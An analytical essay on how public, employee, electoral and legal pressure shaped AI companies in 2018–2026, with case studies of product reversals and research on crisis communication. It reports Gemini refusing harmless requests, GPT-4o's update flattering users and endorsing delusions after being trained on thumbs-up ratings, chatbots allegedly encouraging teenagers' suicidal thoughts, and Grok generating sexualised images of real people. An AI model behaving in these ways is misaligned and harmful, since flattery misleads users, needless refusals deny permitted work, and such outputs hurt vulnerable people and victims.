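In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is easy when another supplier offers much the same thing.

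Claude could do most of what people used ChatGPT for, and it had a free version. A new feature also let users import what another chatbot had stored about them, which made switching easier. Leaving a social network is harder, because a person's friends and family would have to move too. That may be why so many Britons use social media despite disliking the companies that run it.

Anthropic also differed from OpenAI on the point in dispute, having refused the Pentagon deal. Customers angry about the deal seem to have wanted to reward that refusal. Google's Gemini was just as easy to download, but its American downloads rose by only 9% a day that Friday and Saturday, compared with 37% and 51% for Claude. After an incident in which all the large developers had behaved similarly, a boycott would have no obvious beneficiary.

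The revolt didn't require a majority of the country. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 45% of Americans supported the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44% opposed it. The question did not specify surveillance of Americans, which would probably have been less popular. But Generation Z, whose members know AI tools best, opposed it by 58% to 36%, and opposed the use of AI to select military targets by 69% to 24%. A developer can therefore face a backlash over an issue that divides the public evenly, if the people who object are its customers and can switch to a competitor.

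### Google's employees and Project Maven

Employees can put more pressure on a developer than the same number of customers, because they are expensive to replace and know what the company is doing. The best-known case began in March 2018, when the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and roughly a dozen resigned.

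The signatories made up about 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, which had about 85,000 employees at the time. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, chief executive Sundar Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

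The protest did not stop Project Maven, which continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The Pentagon also had a substitute in 2026, when OpenAI took on classified work. Employees can keep their own company out of a project, but the only effect may be that a competitor with fewer objections takes it over.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Some employees objected, but not on the scale of 2018. Five months later, Google received a Pentagon contract like xAI's.

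Google had meanwhile cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which must have made its remaining staff more cautious. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made military work more acceptable in the technology industry. Nobody can say which of these changes mattered most, but whether a company keeps a promise depends on whether the people who demanded it can still enforce it.

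Employees have the most power when nearly all of them can leave together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. But these employees were defending their chief executive, and many stood to gain from an upcoming share sale. A protest that would cost the company a lucrative contract is much harder to organise.

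### Protest and violence

People who are neither customers nor employees can still protest. Most demonstrations in 2026 were about data centres, such as one in October outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Protesters can delay a project by influencing local officials, but those officials have much less power over how a company trains or sells a chatbot.

In April 2026, hostility to the industry turned violent when an attacker targeted Altman's home. Little is known about how the attack affected public opinion. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm was almost the same before and after it, so the attack doesn't seem to have made people more sympathetic or more hostile to the industry for long. Opposition to local data centres kept rising that spring. Neither measure shows what people thought of the attack itself, since they could condemn it without changing their minds about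 AI.

### What candidates ran on

Voters could act on their disapproval in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Democrats took control of both houses of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

Many Democrats campaigned against data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, helped by an advertisement accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) put Democratic-aligned spending on advertisements against data centres at $140 million. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms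 foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

These campaigns were mainly about bills, subsidies and who benefits, and had little to do with AI incidents. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt the world was changing too fast and that they were losing control of it (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

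### What the industry's money bought

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the same elections, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not pay for election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

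The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. By either figure, this one primary took more than a quarter of all the AI money. Bores lost, but his defeat did not give Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

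After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Andrews cited the spending as further evidence for the "Data Center Darline" nickname. In October, Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

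A super PAC can claim an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its win rate would be an equally poor measure of its influence.

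### What the results show about voters

Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This is weak evidence that voters punished politicians for supporting the AI industry without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. If 87% of the Republicans in close races were boosters, a random set of 15 losers would include about 13 of them. Newsweek also reported that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. Two out of five is 40%, and the higher figure apparently includes Graham, who was counted as a recipient of AI money rather than as a booster.

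The national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for most of the defeats. Republicans backed by the pro-safety network generally lost as well. In Florida, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat with support from Leading the Future. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had become more sceptical of data centres before the election and lost anyway. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also become more sceptical of them and won.

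Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In a post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, which put it at the bottom of the list, according to the firm's Brent Buchanan. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor. The questions probably explain most of the gap, since a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as decisive. NBC's exit polls also found that the economy was the main concern, according to Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*.

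AI had become a more prominent issue by the autumn, even if it decided few votes. Boudreau reports that 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December. When asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, Buchanan's respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So an elected official could regulate AI firms with little fear of a public outcry.

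Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters wanted, because each one asked about a specific proposal. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for data centres and other developments. These places were not a random sample, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people already care about the issue, but it is hard to attribute 40 wins out of 41 to that alone.

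Ballot measures give voters an easy way to act on their disapproval, somewhat as Claude gave ChatGPT's users an easy substitute. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. To punish a senator for supporting data centres, they would have had to vote for a party they disagreed with on almost everything else. Where there was a local measure, they could vote against the data centre and for the senator.

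## How companies reverse products and policies under pressure

In a policy reversal, a company withdraws or changes a product, rule or contract after criticism. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within three days, but Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, took a year after a lawsuit over a boy's death to announce that minors could no longer chat freely with them.

The table compares six reversals involving AI products. The elapsed time runs from the first major report, which in two cases was news of a lawsuit, to the change that most directly addressed the complaint.

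| Case | Trigger | First major report | First company response | Reversal | Time elapsed | What changed | Later undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images | Historically inaccurate pictures of people | Week of 19 February 2024 | Google admitted inaccuracies that week | 22 February 2024 | Under a week | No pictures of people | Yes, from August 2024, with a newer model |
| GPT-4o update | Excessive flattery | Weekend of 26 April 2025 | New instructions to the model, 27 April | 28 April 2025 | 1–2 days | Previous version restored | No |
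| GPT-4o removal | Users lost a model they liked | 7 August 2025 | A promise to restore it, within a day | 8 August 2025 | About a day | Paying users could choose it again | Yes, on 13 February 2026 |
| Character.AI and minors | Death of a 14-year-old | October 2024 | Limits on sexual chats, the same day | 29 October 2025, complete by 25 November | About a year | No open-ended chats for under-18s | No sign of it |
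| ChatGPT and minors | Death of a 16-year-old | 26 August 2025 | A promise of better safeguards, the same day | 29 September 2025 | 34 days | Parental controls, later age prediction | No sign of it |
| Grok's images | Sexualised pictures of real people | 2 January 2026 | An automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies" | 9 and 14 January 2026 | 7 and 12 days | Paying users only, then limits for everyone | No, but large gaps remained |

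Response times depend heavily on the starting date. xAI took eight months to act, rather than a week, if the count starts in May 2025, when the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photographs. The six cases also include only companies that made some kind of change, so the comparison may help explain why some reversals were quicker than others, but it can't show how often pressure works.

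### Google turns off pictures of people

About three weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot became able to create images of people, users noticed that it was inaccurately putting people of colour into historical scenes. Critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The pictures went viral that week, and on Thursday Google stopped Gemini from depicting people at all (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

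Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, apologised the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and described two faults. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical group. Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

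Public anger appears to have caused this reversal almost by itself. No court or regulator is known to have threatened Google over the pictures, and the company acted too quickly for a legal case to have got far. The pause also caused little disruption, because the feature was too new for many people to have come to depend on it and the rest of Gemini kept working.

Turning the feature off ended the complaints but did not fix the fault, and it also blocked harmless pictures of people. Google began to bring back images of people in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer image model. Raghavan had promised extensive testing but published no figures on how often the original went wrong, so outsiders had no baseline for judging the replacement. No second scandal on that scale followed, which is encouraging but weak evidence of a fix, since users may have lost interest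 in looking for mistakes.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It also supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

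OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update made its model more flattering. During training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user with a hopeless business plan may well give a thumbs-up to "brilliant idea" but not to "check your costs first." OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

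Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company went ahead. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving properly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

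There is no sign of legal pressure in this case. The effect of public complaints is harder to separate from that of OpenAI's own observations, because the company says it was monitoring both user feedback and internal signals that weekend. Its engineers might have withdrawn the update without public complaints, though probably not by Monday.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. Nearly ten months later, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in place, so it published no score showing how much the rollback had helped. The company promised to add such a test and to let personality or honesty problems block a release, even when other metrics looked good. Those changes, if OpenAI made them, did more to prevent a repeat than the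 rollback did.

### Paying users get GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but so many paying customers asked for the older model back that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers regained access. OpenAI (2026) explained that they had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

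User complaints clearly caused this reversal, because nobody had a legal right to GPT-4o and no regulator had asked OpenAI to restore it. The people complaining could cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI could satisfy them at little cost because it was still running the model for outside developers.

OpenAI soon faced legal pressure in the opposite direction. Less than three weeks after GPT-4o's return, the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company over his conversations with the model, and more lawsuits about it followed in November. The families' lawyers called dangerous much the same warm, agreeable manner that subscribers had wanted back.

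OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the figure counts free users, who couldn't select the model, the share among subscribers must have been higher. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

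OpenAI did not reverse the second removal. Fewer people used the model by then, and they had more time to prepare. The lawsuits may also have made OpenAI more eager to remove it, but the company gave only commercial reasons, so this is speculation.

### Teenage deaths and new rules for minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming intimate relationships with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and the same day it introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, which misdates the death to 2023. New filters take more than a day to build, so the company had presumably been working on them already, perhaps because it knew a lawsuit or a news story was coming.

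Character.AI took further measures in December 2024, after more families had sued. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* lists a link to a suicide prevention line when conversations touched on self-harm, and a reminder after an hour of chatting. The company also promised parental controls showing how long children spent on the app and which characters they talked to most. These steps changed what the chatbots said and what parents could see, but a lonely teenager could still spend the evening talking to a character that seemed to love them.

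Legal pressure increased during 2025. In May, a federal judge allowed most of the Setzer family's case to proceed. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and several other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. In October, California adopted a law on companion chatbots, and on 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

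The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and the limit would fall to zero by 25 November, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. The rule affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This cast doubt on its earlier measures, which were mostly better content controls.

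Public anger and legal pressure are hard to separate in this case. Character.AI cited news reports, questions from regulators, and the views of safety experts and parents. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to lawmakers and lawsuits. But many of the angriest parents were suing, and coverage of their cases helped get the senators involved. Still, the order of events suggests that legal pressure mattered more at the end. The company had responded to a year of terrible publicity by adding filters, warnings and parental controls, but it gave up two million users only when Congress was considering forcing it to.

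### ChatGPT's limits for teenagers

OpenAI responded faster to a similar lawsuit but made a smaller change. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 29 September it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

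By late January 2026, OpenAI had also introduced age prediction in most markets. The system applies stricter rules to users it estimates are under 18. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI did not exclude minors from its main product, which many of them use for homework.

The lawsuit probably determined the timing of the parental controls, which OpenAI announced within a week of the suit and released about a month after it. Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI said it had introduced the system to support a less restricted version of ChatGPT for adults, and it had already said it would let adults generate erotic content. To sell such a version, OpenAI needs to know which users are adults, so it might have built the same system even if nobody had sued.

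### Whether the age limits work

How well a ban on minors works depends on how well the company can identify them. The day after Character.AI announced its ban, Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks, although child safety advocates praised the ban.

Suppose that two million of Character.AI's 20 million users are minors, and that its age check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. At these invented error rates, the check would miss 200,000 minors and lock out 900,000 adults. A stricter check would catch more minors but also anger more adults, the users the company is still allowed to keep.

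Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force since 25 November 2025, but this does not show how many teenagers get around it. Even if age checks worked perfectly, that would not show whether the ban prevents deaths, because suicide has many causes and a teenager who loses one chatbot may turn to another with fewer safeguards. Some teenagers may also lose something they valued. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, noted that at least two studies suggest AI companions can help with loneliness, though it warned against treating this as established.

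The courts have not ruled on cause in these cases either. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, including Setzer's. A settlement compensates the family without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A user would reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly beneath the original. Some of the people in the photos were children. Some users also asked Grok to add blood and bruises to the images.

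Apps that make sexualised images of people had existed for years, but Grok brought this ability to a large social network. A 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January 2026 found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's images. Some of the images it covers may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

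Governments reacted sooner than in any of the other five cases. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) appeared on 2 January. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes complaints coming from around the world by 6 January.

| Date, 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | Musk jokes about a picture of a toaster in a bikini |
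| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister says all options are open; Japan asks X for improvements | Only paying subscribers can get images from Grok's public account |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Grok's account stops putting real people in revealing clothing, for all users |
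| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block | xAI has agreed to remove certain tools |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block; 35 American state attorneys general call on xAI to stop the images | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block | |
| 3 February | French investigators search X's offices in Paris | |

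The first restriction, on 9 January, was very weak. It stopped people without a subscription from asking Grok for pictures in public replies, but they could still use the "Edit image" button on X and Grok's own app and website. Perhaps xAI hoped that people would behave better once it had their payment details, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress women in pictures, which harmed the victims just as much.

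Under the second restriction, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any location. X would also "geoblock" the creation of such pictures, blocking it only where the pictures were illegal, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

### Anger and law in the Grok case

The geoblock in the second restriction looks like a response to the law, because a company responding only to public disgust would have little reason to vary its rules by country. The restriction's ban on edits by Grok's account applied everywhere, including places where no law required it, so public anger may explain that part better. However, a single worldwide rule is also simpler to run and may reassure many regulators at once.

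The dates also suggest that the authorities had some influence. X introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline and its second on the day California announced its investigation. But by then governments were making new threats almost daily, so a restriction on almost any date would have coincided with one. Ministers were also responding to public anger, without which there might have been no deadline. xAI might then have continued to answer journalists with an automatic insult.

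Grok kept operating in the United States with little government interference, as Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Neither company removed it. Apple and Google may have pressured Musk's companies in private, which would be another influence that wouldn't show up in the public dates.

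### What Grok could still do

X's new curbs reduced the number of sexualised images Grok posted publicly, but Grok could still make them. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after X announced the curbs. Grok still sexualised people in some of the pictures, even when the reporters warned it that the subjects had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's account of the same test, adds that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before.

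The test shows that a determined user could still get such pictures. The nine reporters set out to find failures, so their results don't show how common failures were among ordinary users. The fall in public posts helped victims, because public humiliation was a large part of the harm. But privately made pictures can still circulate, and they are harder for victims or regulators to find.

In March, xAI restricted Grok's image generator to paying subscribers on its app and website too, perhaps as much because of the cost of generating free images as for safety. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. Five months after the supposed fix, the problem was smaller and less visible but far from solved.

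### The investigations

The formal investigations have been much slower than the political reaction. Ofcom called X's restrictions "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept its case open (Ofcom (2026)). If it finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

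On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks technology regulation. The British law covers X, where users share content with each other, but not every chatbot that talks to one person at a time. Ofcom could therefore investigate pictures on X but not the ones people made in the separate Grok app. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled.

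By 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom then set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography without reaching a finding, and concentrated on illegal content.

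The European Commission's case was also unresolved in early December, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions to the network, and whether it should have submitted a special report on them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had published under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

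Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules when it is so slow to enforce the ones it has. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, almost a year after the pictures spread widely on X. The ban may still be useful, because it should be easier to apply than a general duty to manage risk. But a victim who complained in January 2026 is still waiting for a decision under the older law.

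### What predicts a quick reversal

The three fastest reversals were the easiest to carry out. Google could turn off a feature, and OpenAI could return to an earlier version of a model or restore access to one it was still running. Age limits take longer because the company has to build a new system and then decide how many adults it is willing to inconvenience.

Ease can't be the whole explanation, because xAI, like Google, could have stopped its model from making any pictures of people until it had fixed the problem. Google did this in under a week over pictures that were mostly embarrassing, while xAI, faced with sexualised pictures of children, began by charging for access. The companies wanted different things from their products. Google had tried to make Gemini inoffensive and failed, whereas xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for Grok's image generator, and Vergnolle argues that it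 left out safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI also had few people available to fix anything, since its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

Complaints from paying users seem to speed up a reversal when those users want something back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in about a day for a group that later proved to be a tiny share of its users. When the complaint is that a product harms other people, paying users may instead slow a reversal. xAI's first restriction let subscribers keep using the feature that victims were complaining about. Victims who had never subscribed could not threaten to cancel, and for Setzer's mother the best way to pressure Character.AI was a lawsuit.

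How quickly regulators can help such people depends on which power they use. Indonesia blocked Grok eight days after the first major reports without having to prove a breach in court, and the Philippines obtained a commitment from xAI within five days of its own block. Ofcom and the European Commission have to gather evidence and hear the company's side before they can impose a fine. This protects companies from hasty punishment, but it also means that any fine comes long after it is first threatened.

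The age-verification fault on X suggests that regulators can get quick results even during a slow investigation. Ofcom identified a specific problem that X could fix without giving up anything it valued, and X fixed it at once. The demand that Grok stop sexualising people was broader and conflicted with a feature that xAI had promoted and some customers wanted.

Companies did not act faster in these cases when the harm was more severe. Flattery and inaccurate pictures led to full withdrawals within days, while the deaths of teenagers and the sexual abuse of women and children through Grok led to partial measures over weeks or months. That pattern could be partly chance, since there are only six cases and three are from OpenAI. But it may also reflect how much each company stood to lose. OpenAI lost almost nothing when it withdrew a flattering update that was three days old, whereas Character.AI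 had to give up a tenth of its users.

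## What companies say after an incident, and whether it works

Most companies that respond to an AI incident only make a statement. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI harms. AI companies made public statements in 46% of cases, changed a system's design in 10%, compensated somebody in 5% and retired a product or feature in 4%. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human readers on the type of response 87% of the time. The true shares for redesign and compensation are probably higher, because companies often fix faults and settle claims without telling reporters.

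Companies' statements after an incident range from full apologies to flat denials. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its self-driving system, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

### Coombs's theory of crisis communication

The best-known guide to such statements is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs set out in 2007. Coombs observes that people look for the cause of a bad event and get angry with whoever could have prevented it. He concludes that the more responsible a company seems, the more responsibility it should accept in its reply.

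The company's first duty is to the people at risk. Before it considers its reputation, it should tell them how to protect themselves, explain what happened and what it is doing to prevent a repeat, and express concern for the victims.

Next, the company works out how much blame to expect. People hardly blame a company for a "victim" crisis, such as a natural disaster or product tampering, because the company suffers too. They blame it a little for an accident, such as a technical fault, and heavily for a preventable crisis, in which its staff made an avoidable mistake or knowingly did wrong. If the company has had similar crises before, or is known for treating people badly, a victim crisis does as much damage as an accident, and an accident does as much as a preventable crisis.

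The expected blame then determines the reply. The AI examples in this table are not Coombs's own.

| Type of crisis | Possible AI example | Reply if the company has a good record | Reply if it has a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Vandals burn a driverless taxi | Information and sympathy | Excuse |
| Accident | A well-tested chatbot makes an unforeseen mistake | Excuse | Apology or compensation |
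| Preventable | Managers ignore a fault that staff reported | Apology or compensation | Apology or compensation |

An excuse here means arguing that the company did not intend the harm or could not control its cause. Coombs recommends denial only for false rumours and for accusations that the company can refute. He also warns against combining denial with an excuse or an apology, presumably because a company can't convincingly regret something it says it didn't do.

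Coombs argues that a full apology is not always the safest response. In earlier experiments, a full apology after an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse offered with information and sympathy. An apology also costs more, and it may lead people to conclude that the accident was worse than they had thought.

Following Coombs's advice seems to help, but not very much. *Why scapegoating can ruin an apology* (Youk and Park, 2023) cites a 2016 analysis that pooled the results of many studies. The correlation between a company's responsibility for a crisis and its reputation was −0.54, while the correlation between following the advice and a more effective response was 0.23. Squaring each correlation gives a rough measure of shared variation, which is about 29% for responsibility and reputation, and about 5% for following the advice and how well the response works.

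AI failures are also hard to place in the table. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can call this a technical fault, while critics call it the predictable result of too little testing before release. Both may be accurate, but the first calls for an excuse and the second for an apology.

### Experiments on apologies and excuses

Youk and Park tested two kinds of apology on 392 South Koreans. Participants imagined having recently bought a car with faulty seat belts, then read about an accident in which the same fault had caused severe casualties. The manufacturer apologised to all of them, but offered half compensation and told the other half that somebody else was to blame. Participants considered the apology with compensation more appropriate, which fully explained why it was better for the company's reputation.

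Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that scapegoating ruined the apology. No group read a plain apology, so the difference could mean that compensation helped, scapegoating hurt, or both. The fault was mechanical, too, and people may judge software faults differently.

An experiment on a chatbot failure makes blaming others look less harmful. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) gave 586 Americans a news story about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then replied, with or without expressing empathy, that customers had misused the chatbot. Prahl and Goh (2021), who reviewed 23 AI failures and the statements that followed, call this tactic "mirroring". Microsoft used it in its first comment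 on Tay, which accused users of abusing the chatbot.

| Who the news story blamed | Airline's reputation, reply without empathy | Airline's reputation, reply with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.96 | 4.28 |
| The airline, chatbot or developer | 3.46 | 4.29 |

On this seven-point scale, empathy improved the airline's reputation by about 0.3 points when the news story also blamed customers and by 0.8 when it didn't. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues are inconsistent about how they grouped the stories, so the difference between these two figures is less certain than the benefit of empathy, which appears in both. They conclude that blaming customers empathetically can protect a company. But the airline blamed its customers in every version, so the experiment shows only that blaming them with empathy is better than blaming them without it. An apology might have worked better than either.

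Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise for their own mistakes, describes one study in which an explanation restored less trust than a promise to do better. In another, explanations made people think the machine was more capable. Someone dealing directly with a machine that has made a mistake is in a rather different position from a newspaper reader judging a company, so neither result is a safe guide to what a company should say.

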